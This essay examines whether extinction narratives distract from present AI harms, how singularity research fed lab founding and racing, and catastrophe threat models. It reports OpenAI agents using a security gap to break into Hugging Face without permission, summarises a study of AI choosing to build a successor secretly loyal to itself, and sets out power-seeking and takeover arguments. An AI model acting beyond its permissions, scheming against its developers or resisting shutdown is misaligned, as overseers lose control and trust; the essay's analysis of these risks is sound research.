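Even before ChatGPT was released, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing issues.

The dispute grew much larger in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% in a post that drew 37 million views. Within a week, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario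 Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for slower AI development.

Critics disagree about why people in the AI industry talk of extinction. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, says she hears a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and an apocalypse if they don't. She links this message to the companies' stock-market listings and hopes of defence contracts. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks the executives' sincerity hardly matters because talk of extinction is convenient for them either way.

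The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, also thinks the fear is sincere. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, credits Coxon with revealing what people at these companies believe, but doubts that their technical expertise gives them much insight into how the world works.

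The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that people who sincerely think humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. On this view, belief in superintelligence distracts the companies themselves. Newport also dismisses recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, partly because of AI, which makes his dismissal look too quick, but his argument about carelessness doesn't depend on that dismissal.

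People who complain of distraction may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| What people say is diverted | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Public attention | People who hear about extinction care less about present harms |
| Money and talent | Donors and researchers would otherwise have worked on present harms |
| Regulation | Officials drop, weaken or delay rules on present harms |
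| Blame | Companies avoid penalties or criticism for harm they have already done |

Ball is concerned about public attention, and so is Albergotti (2026), whose *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* warns that people who blindly believe in extinction will miss the risk that AI destabilises the economy or society. Marcus focuses on money, Lennard on blame, and Gebru on both regulation and blame. The literary scholar James O'Sullivan had already made all four claims in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in December 2025. It describes the discussion of superintelligence as a strategy for power that makes the companies building AI look like humanity's reluctant guardians.

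### The argument in two premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, noticed that critics mostly made the case in interviews and opinion pieces, so they reconstructed it as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets AI companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
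2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They find no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment, and say ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. Executives have dominated policy discussions in many industries because they have money and power, and those at tobacco and energy companies did so while playing down risks. They dispute the second premise by arguing that attention is not always fixed. Someone who asks how AI could kill everyone has to think about many kinds of danger, including some that exist now.

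They concede that there could be some distraction. Their objections are also stronger partly because of how they set out the argument. Premise 1 is false if any of the four effects is missing, but critics may need only one of them to make their case. If politicians neglected biased software because they were busy with superintelligence, that would be a distraction even if investors had never heard of either.

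Some of their counterexamples are weak too. One is that Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" in 2024 and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will fix an embarrassing product, but it is little evidence that the company would accept a law against biased products. Readers may also want to know that one of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, though the affiliation doesn't affect the logic of the argument.

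### Do readers stop caring?

The best evidence concerns public attention. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses and 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

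Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate present harms lower.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of present harms after headlines about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability +0.18 (5-point scale) |
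| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood +0.36, impact −0.42 (10-point scale) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability +0.12 (5-point scale), likelihood +0.07, impact +0.11 (10-point scale) |

Of these six changes, only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment fits the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, they could expect three or four to look significant at the usual 5% level. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed significance, with a p-value of 0.051, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Only the rise of 0.18 in the first experiment remained clearly significant. It is the opposite of distraction, because people who read about extinction became slightly more convinced that AI could also do ordinary damage.

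The headlines about extinction did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both experiments that measured it. But participants in the third experiment still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

These ratings measure opinion, and people can give every danger the highest rating. Budgets and news space are limited, so an editor who runs Coxon's warning may have to drop a story about deepfakes. Participants never had to make such a choice. They also read only five headlines, while the public had seen them for years. The experiments therefore can't show what donors fund or which bills legislators pass. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, likewise counts the result against a simple version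 of the distraction claim about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists rarely ask where its numbers come from. The experiments don't refute this complaint either, because readers may still care about fraud while hearing mostly from people who build AI.

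### Money and careers

O'Sullivan argues that philanthropists associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have put significant money into AI safety, and that this funding shapes what researchers study. He says young researchers choose to work on superintelligence rather than present harms because that is where the funding and prestige are. He gives no figures. Marcus guesses that people who warn of extinction have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

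Swoboda and colleagues cite an estimate that investors put $25.2 billion into generative AI in 2023. Marcus's figure for the field's entire funding, a billion dollars, is about 4% of that. O'Sullivan says that people who could have worked on explainable AI are joining companies that build ever larger language models, but the salaries at those companies are probably a bigger cause of this shift than grants for safety research. O'Sullivan and Marcus would reply that stories about superintelligence help attract the investment that pays those salaries.

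It also matters what donors would have funded instead. When Open Philanthropy made AI its largest new commitment in 2016, the obvious alternatives were its other areas, and nothing suggests that the money would otherwise have gone to research on biased algorithms. A grant can take money from other good causes without taking any from research on AI's present harms. Careers are different, because a student who is good at machine learning might be choosing between alignment and fairness, and fairness research loses a potential researcher if the student chooses alignment.

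Swoboda and colleagues' main evidence against diversion is a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on AI ethics still received funding. This makes a collapse in support unlikely, but funding could still be lower than it would have been without attention to a singularity. To measure any diversion, researchers would need to ask donors and graduates what they would otherwise have funded or worked on. The current evidence on money and talent is too limited to support either side with much confidence.

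### What regulators do with their time

Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion to O'Sullivan from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025. Swoboda and colleagues point out that the order addressed bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan replies in effect that it mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strongest obligations for large models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Both descriptions are accurate. The order shows more attention to present harms when judged by the topics it covered than by the binding duties it placed on companies.

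Britain is a better example for O'Sullivan because its Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, concentrated on extreme risks. The other side has a better example in California, which passed laws on some present harms before it passed one on catastrophic risk. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. The state adopted a law on that risk a year later.

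These examples don't show what officials would otherwise have done with their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that powerful agendas in AI governance can hide already documented harms, including economic and environmental damage. A good test would compare how many staff and enforcement actions agencies devoted to those harms before and after they took on frontier AI. Counting laws wouldn't be enough, because an agency can move its inspectors to other work while a law remains in force.

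In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Her example was a set of voluntary safety standards that Trump and leading AI executives had signed two days earlier, according to the transcript published by Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*.

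If she is right, we would expect voluntary standards. But companies in many industries ask for self-regulation without any talk of extinction. Fear of extinction has also led people to demand much stricter rules. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions recent legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until federal oversight is in place. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would not choose to frighten legislators into that.

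### Who gets the blame

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of the claim about blame. Many reports said OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue". Ball objects that this makes a company's mistake sound like a natural disaster. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left its model a route to the internet. Ball adds that staff could have switched the system off at any time if they had been watching. Newport compares the test to sending experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

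They are right that OpenAI was responsible. People who fear an intelligence explosion have no reason to disagree, because a company that cannot contain today's agents is what worries them. The two explanations are also compatible, since the engineers left a security gap and the agents used it without permission. A description should include both, because the agents' actions made the mistake more dangerous than an ordinary security lapse but don't excuse the company.

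Ball's example shows that journalists chose misleading words. A court or regulator letting OpenAI off because its AI had "gone rogue" would be stronger evidence of distraction. Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert whom Ball also cites, says more cautiously that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. That is plausible, and accepting it doesn't require knowing executives' motives.

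Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the executives issued their warnings just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition had been growing for months, and Coxon set off the September warnings, so the timing could easily be a coincidence. Warnings would also be an odd way to calm the public. Lennard notes that AI stocks fell during the same days, and by November Duran was calling the midterm elections "a crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's ambitions. Swoboda and colleagues had predicted that the strategy would be risky, because a public frightened by future AI would probably want more control over present AI too.

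### Where the two concerns meet

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price responds to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He asks why people shouldn't care about both AI's current harms and the risk of extinction. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason for some people to study extinction, but it doesn't determine how many should. Price admits that time and money are limited, and recommends that the same community deal with both kinds of risk so that specialists don't duplicate work or miss connections.

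*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing AI may magnify other existential risks. For example, if deepfakes destroy trust between governments, they will find it harder to agree on a response to a pandemic or a dangerous AI. Even someone who cares only about preventing extinction would then have a reason to fight deepfakes.

Some safeguards would also help with both present harms and the risks of a singularity. If companies had to report serious incidents, a report on the Hugging Face break-in would be useful to a security officer worried about hacking this year and to a researcher worried about losing control of superintelligence. Outside auditors with access to a company's internal systems could check whether its models discriminate and whether they evade supervision, although the two checks would need different experts. O'Sullivan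 himself suggests making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous AI research. Chan and colleagues, who fear an intelligence explosion, ask for similar measures.

Whether laws aimed at catastrophic risk also address present harms depends on how legislators write them. If companies have to report only catastrophes, they can leave out software that unfairly rejects job applicants. If a law covers only the largest models, it will miss the devices that, according to O'Sullivan, track Amazon warehouse workers' movements and automatically fire those who fall behind. Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed the bill, saying it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might prove just as disruptive.

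In other cases, people have to choose. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of training data. Someone worried about present harms may want a company to spend heavily on removing bias and toxic language from it, while someone worried about superintelligence may expect that work to do nothing about the danger they fear. People may also disagree about secrecy. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers go faster, which makes sense if the main danger is an intelligence explosion but is much harder to accept if it is a powerful company that outsiders can't hold to account.

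Staffing may be the most common conflict, and the easiest to resolve. Suppose an agency has 20 people who inspect hiring software, and a new law requires it to inspect frontier AI companies too. If the law provides no money and the agency moves ten of them to the new work, it can inspect only half as much hiring software. Funding for ten new inspectors would let the agency continue all its existing work.

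## Could the research make a catastrophe more likely?

In 2012, Karnofsky suspected that the Singularity Institute's arguments would steer people towards a more dangerous kind of AI. By then, the institute had helped a company that wanted to build human-level AI find its first major investor. Research on the singularity could also increase the danger if it made rival AI developers hurry, showed them how to work faster, or gave AI systems stories about hostile machines to imitate.

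### Founders who feared AI

In 2010, the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the brain can. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people were interested in AI at the time, and that all three men had a connection to Yudkowsky. One of them, Shane Legg, had proposed a formal definition of machine intelligence in his thesis and won a prize for it from the Canadian Singularity Institute, according to TEDAI's *The Transformative Potential of AGI — and When it Might Arrive*.

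DeepMind's founders met their investor, Peter Thiel, through the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, which he had helped start and fund. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference, while Metz and colleagues say that Yudkowsky introduced them and describe a party at Thiel's house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, had prepared for a year and hoped to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into the new company. The founders believed they were the right people to build AGI because they understood the risks.

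About two years later, Hassabis met Elon Musk, who planned to colonise Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He lost his influence when Google bought the company, and he fell out with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

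OpenAI came out of the same worries. In a May 2015 email published in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sam Altman told Musk that people almost certainly couldn't stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A commenter there adds that both men had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They founded OpenAI with several researchers that December. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) summarises documents from a 2026 trial, which show that the founders presented OpenAI as an alternative to DeepMind. In 2021, Dario Amodei and others who thought OpenAI had become too commercial started Anthropic. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the one before it, but also added another competitor.

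In February 2023, Altman posted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, describes the post as a retort to a critic who blamed people like Altman for the coming end of humanity, so he had a reason to exaggerate. Reporting by Metz and colleagues supports the DeepMind claim, but the OpenAI claim depends mostly on Altman's word.

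### Would the companies have appeared anyway?

Companies were already competing for AI researchers before OpenAI existed. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise ordinary objects surprisingly well. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million, so they held an auction, which Google won with a bid of $44 million. Their discovery did not come from fear of the singularity, and its commercial uses were obvious. By the end of that year, Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. *Book review*, a discussion of a book about Hassabis, says that Thiel had stopped investing by then because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream.

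Altman remembers the period differently. He told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). Both memories may be accurate. Large companies were happy to pay for neural networks that improved their products, while few people would admit to trying to match the human mind. So powerful neural networks would almost certainly have been developed without singularity research, but companies that openly aimed at AGI might have appeared several years later. Musk may be an exception. Another commenter on the email archive suspects that someone with his ambition would have found another reason to build AI himself.

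The same ideas also drew people into safety research, as Burden et al. note, which makes the overall effect harder to judge. Suppose safety work began in 2010 and dangerous AI arrives in 2030, but without the research the work would have begun in 2018 and the AI would have arrived in 2034. People then have 20 years to prepare instead of 16. But they gained eight early years, when hardly anyone knew what the dangerous systems would look like, and lost four late ones, when they could have studied similar systems. If specific safety research is worth ten times as much when people do it late, as Ord thought plausible in 2014, the four lost years would have been worth more for that research than the eight gained.

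Worried founders at first tried to make up for this by running safer companies. DeepMind's founders would sell only to a buyer who agreed to keep their technology out of military use and let an independent board oversee AGI. Facebook offered them more money than Google but refused the conditions, so they chose Google. Altman planned something similar for OpenAI. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

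These arrangements have not held up well. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023 because it no longer trusted him to build AI for humanity's benefit, but it reinstated him within five days under pressure from investors and staff. Musk later took OpenAI to court over its founding mission. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, so the case did not settle whether the company had kept its promises.

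Recruitment is the best documented way this research may have increased the risk. The people involved have described it publicly, and their private emails largely agree with those accounts. But nobody knows whether, without the research, these companies would have started six months later or ten years later.

### Whoever gets there first

Altman's argument for beating Google is also an argument for racing. It is much more persuasive if an intelligence explosion is possible, because a small lead could then become a very large one. Ord lists this among the dangers of recursive self-improvement. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rival, and its progress becomes ten times as fast. Six months later, it is five years ahead, measured at the old pace. A company that expects this has a strong reason to skip a three-month safety test. In Conitzer's game, the same belief would raise the gain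 from starting, so a party that would otherwise hold back might go ahead.

People can cause some of this harm just by talking about a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that race rhetoric can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and can increase the risk of conflict. They also consider how to describe AI in ways that make cooperation easier. In a well-known Cold War example of such rhetoric, John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was actually well ahead, but it went on to expand its missile force enormously.

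OpenAI's early emails often describe AI development as a race. Musk wrote of DeepMind, "If they win, it will be really bad news" (Transformer, *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*). Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". By 2017, the founders had begun to fear one another, and two of them warned Musk that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*). The fear that one person or company would win everything had led to the founding of OpenAI as a second competitor, and then to a struggle for control within it.

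The pursuit of profit would have produced some kind of race even without this research. Microsoft, Google and Baidu didn't need to believe in an intelligence explosion to bid for Hinton's team. But commercial rivals can usually do well in second place, as Pepsi does behind Coca-Cola. The idea that second place is worthless, or fatal, comes largely from arguments about superintelligence. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis told an audience at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and that he worried about a race to the bottom.

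Governments may draw the same conclusion and use weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed. If the rival kept control of it, everyone else would be at the rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control, everyone might die. They expect other states to sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. They therefore oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which they think would provoke China.

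A belief in an intelligence explosion can be used to argue against racing, but deterrence by sabotage has its own dangers. Each side has to know when the other has started, and outsiders couldn't have detected Anthropic's recent acceleration from its released models. A government that relied on sabotage might notice too late, or bomb a data centre that was doing harmless work.

Rivals have a reason to race toward an intelligence explosion if they think the winner could control what it had built. If they think the winner would die with everyone else, they have a shared interest in stopping the race. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war, and two years later they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles. But they knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and there has been no comparable example of an intelligence explosion.

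Some signs suggest that fear is encouraging cooperation over AI as well. Hassabis, who thinks we are in the "foothills of the singularity", has asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee companies that build the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Altman, Amodei and Musk called for slower development in September 2026, and Britain wants an international compact. So far these are only requests and plans, while the companies have been racing for a decade. There is better evidence that the research encouraged racing than that it has helped anyone stop.

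### Knowledge that helps the builders

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon is one example. A general idea can also be hazardous without any details, as the idea of a nuclear fission bomb was in 1939. Drawing attention to information that people could already have looked up can be hazardous too. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

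For most of its history, singularity research could do harm mainly by spreading an idea and drawing attention to it. Good's paper contained no instructions for building an ultraintelligent machine, but it gave ambitious readers a reason to want one. This hazard has mostly passed. Chief executives now announce that the singularity has begun, so another paper saying that an intelligence explosion is possible is unlikely to give their engineers the idea.

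Recent research is more specific, so it could be more useful to AI developers. Ord's work on generation time could help a regulator set a minimum or help a company decide which delays to remove first. If experiments turn out to limit progress more than ideas do, governments would have a reason to restrict the computers used for experiments, and companies would have a reason to buy more of them. Benchmarks such as PostTrainBench already serve as both warnings and targets.

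The less an AI developer already knows, the more this research helps it. Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power companies use for research, but the companies can look it up. OpenAI probably learns very little about itself from a public model based on such guesses. A company or government that is far behind and wants to know where to spend its money may learn more. The most hazardous material is evidence from inside the leading companies, and Anthropic removed such evidence from METR's public report.

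Even disclosing how far ahead a developer is may be dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking less care. They found that the danger increases as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities. For example, a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a little less caution might put it in front. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled may have had some of this effect on Anthropic's rivals, although they had already learned much the same from the company's own announcements.

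The reply is that people outside the industry need these measurements too. Legislators can't limit the pace of AI development if only the industry can measure it, and the companies have the most to gain from continuing. This argument seems right for figures on the overall pace of progress, which are very useful to a government and contain little that an engineer could copy. It is much less convincing for details of which methods produced the acceleration.

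### Stories about hostile machines

A language model learns by predicting text, some of which is about AI. When a company later tells the model to act as an AI assistant, the model may draw on the descriptions of AI systems in that text. If most of those systems lie and seize power, the model may do the same. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, and work on the singularity contains many descriptions of AI systems that behave this way.

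*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of the idea. It compared four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a list of terms to remove nearly everything about AI, along with fictional villains such as HAL 9000, which cut about 9% of the text. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of their training data. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehaved, and the other's described AI systems that faced similar temptations and behaved well.

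Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. Another AI system had written the scenarios from well-known texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In that story, an AI called Agent-4 tries to make its successor loyal to itself. In the corresponding scenario, the model chooses between building a successor that follows its developers' goals and building one that secretly preserves the model's own. The table shows how often the models made the misaligned choice before any post-training.

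| What the model read about AI | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents covered situations like those in the article scenarios, while the textbook scenarios tested whether the effect would spread to new situations. Good examples had a large effect on both. Bad examples raised the misaligned share by six percentage points in familiar situations but did not raise it in new ones. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned option half the time, so 51% does not indicate a consistent preference for misbehaviour.

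The gap between 45% and 31% is more worrying, because it suggests that ordinary writing about AI already makes models worse. But the internet has far more stories about killer robots than papers about recursive self-improvement, and Tice and colleagues removed news, technical articles, films and novels along with safety research, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap is due to researchers.

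Post-training reduced the differences without removing them. When Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read only ordinary text. Oddly, the model that had read extra stories about misbehaving AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

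These results are only limited evidence about the models people use every day. The models in the study had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and were orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once and used none of the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading companies now rely on. They tested the models on choices between two written answers, which are much simpler than a long job with real tools and opportunities to cheat. The effects of pretraining might fade more easily in larger models, although Tice and colleagues cite research in which its influence grew with model size. The experiments make self-fulfilling misalignment plausible, but they give no reliable estimate of how much it matters in a system like Claude or ChatGPT.

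### What researchers can do

Researchers can choose whom to introduce, advise and work for. They have the most influence over a company before it gets what it needs from them, just as DeepMind's founders had the most influence before they sold. Promises made at that point need someone outside the company to enforce them, since companies' own boards and ethics committees have given way under pressure. A researcher who refuses to help avoids direct responsibility for what the company does, but may leave it with advisers who care less about the danger.

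To avoid encouraging a race, researchers can stop writing about the winner's advantages as if the winner were certain to control the AI. A paper that estimates how far ahead an intelligence explosion would put the leading developer could also estimate the chance that the developer loses control. Researchers shouldn't hide a real advantage, though, because governments would eventually discover it and would then have good reason to distrust everything else the researchers had told them.

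Researchers should publish selectively when their findings could make a catastrophe more likely. They can publish an estimate of how fast AI is progressing, give regulators and auditors the evidence behind it, and withhold the techniques. The public then has to trust people who have seen more than it has, as readers of METR's report do. If a company decides what to remove, it can also remove whatever embarrasses it, so it would be better for an independent reviewer to decide.

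Delaying publication avoids permanent secrecy, but a delay does more harm when progress is fast. If AI is advancing at ten times its old pace, holding back a result for six months makes it as outdated as a five-year delay would have before. If that result showed that an intelligence explosion had started, the public would find out long after it could do anything about it. A short delay with a fixed end date makes sense for a new technique, but very little sense for a warning.

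Researchers can keep writing about hostile AI even though models may be trained on what they write. The examples of good behavior in Tice and colleagues' study often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so they had to describe that action. Companies could add such examples late in training. In the study, adding half a billion words and word fragments of these examples near the end worked almost as well as spreading ten times as many throughout training. However, models trained on the good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average on tests of general ability.

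Researchers can also put a unique string of characters in a document so that companies can find it and leave it out of training, but this works only if the companies look for the string. The method is most useful for detailed accounts of how people monitor an AI's reasoning, which might help a model detect when it is being monitored. But a model trained without those accounts will also be less useful to researchers who want its help catching deceptive AI.

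## How does it relate to other research on existential risk?

Several arguments for existential risk from AI don't depend on an intelligence explosion, but El Louadi calls the explosion the "foundational premise" of the case. That is a fairly good description of the argument that made the subject famous. If he is right, disproving the explosion would also remove the main reason to fear extinction by AI, and funders could spend the money on preventing pandemics or nuclear war instead.

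### Five ways AI could cause a catastrophe

Bostrom and Yudkowsky feared a sudden takeover, in which AI improves itself so quickly that one system gets far enough ahead of every rival to take control of the world. Two claims suggest that this could be terrible for people: a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and many different goals would give a system the same reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown (the instrumental convergence thesis).

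Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, kept the worry about goals but dropped the sudden takeover. His argument has six premises:

1. By 2070, people will be able to build AI that plans ahead, understands how power works, and outperforms the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power against their makers' wishes than to build ones that merely look safe enough to use.
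4. Some of the systems in use will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage.
5. Together, such systems will permanently disempower humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. He compares advanced AI to chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be cleverer than people. The chimps start out in a laboratory, working for food and entertainment. But they can design vaccines and plan election campaigns, so people will use them to fight the next pandemic or win a Senate seat. People could gradually give the chimps power, even if they suspected that the chimps might one day abuse it.

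Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI systems might not need to be much cleverer than people to become powerful. Software is easy to copy, so a very large number of cooperating systems could be powerful together.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI plotting against people. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people's work. About 60% of America's GDP goes to workers, who spend much of it on what they want. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, companies that kept their human staff would lose to those that didn't. Most people would lose their wages, and with them their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Eventually,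 people might be unable to afford food because AI companies had outbid them for land and energy, even while the economy was growing quickly.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and job losses. People could survive each of these, but together they weaken society until a moderate shock causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh quotes Ord, who reserves "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event. His definition seems too narrow, since people who can never rebuild have lost their future however long the collapse took.

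AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. Swoboda and colleagues treat AI-designed pathogens as misuse, and mention an intelligence explosion only when they discuss AI with the wrong goals. A terrorist would need a model that is good enough at biology, but it wouldn't matter how quickly the model was developed.

| Argument | Does it require rapid self-improvement? | What would rapid self-improvement change? |
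|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Yes | It gives one system its overwhelming lead |
| Power-seeking AI | No | Makes it worse, because people have less time to learn from early failures |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Makes it worse, because laws have less time to adapt, unless a sudden takeover happens first |
| Accumulative risk | No | Largely irrelevant, because the harms can build up without superintelligence |
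| AI-designed pathogens | No | Irrelevant to whether one is possible, but makes it worse if dangerous designs arrive before defences |

El Louadi's phrase therefore fits only the sudden takeover. But an argument that doesn't assume an intelligence explosion still depends on other things going wrong. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process. People form movements, demand new laws and change their minds about technology, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition.

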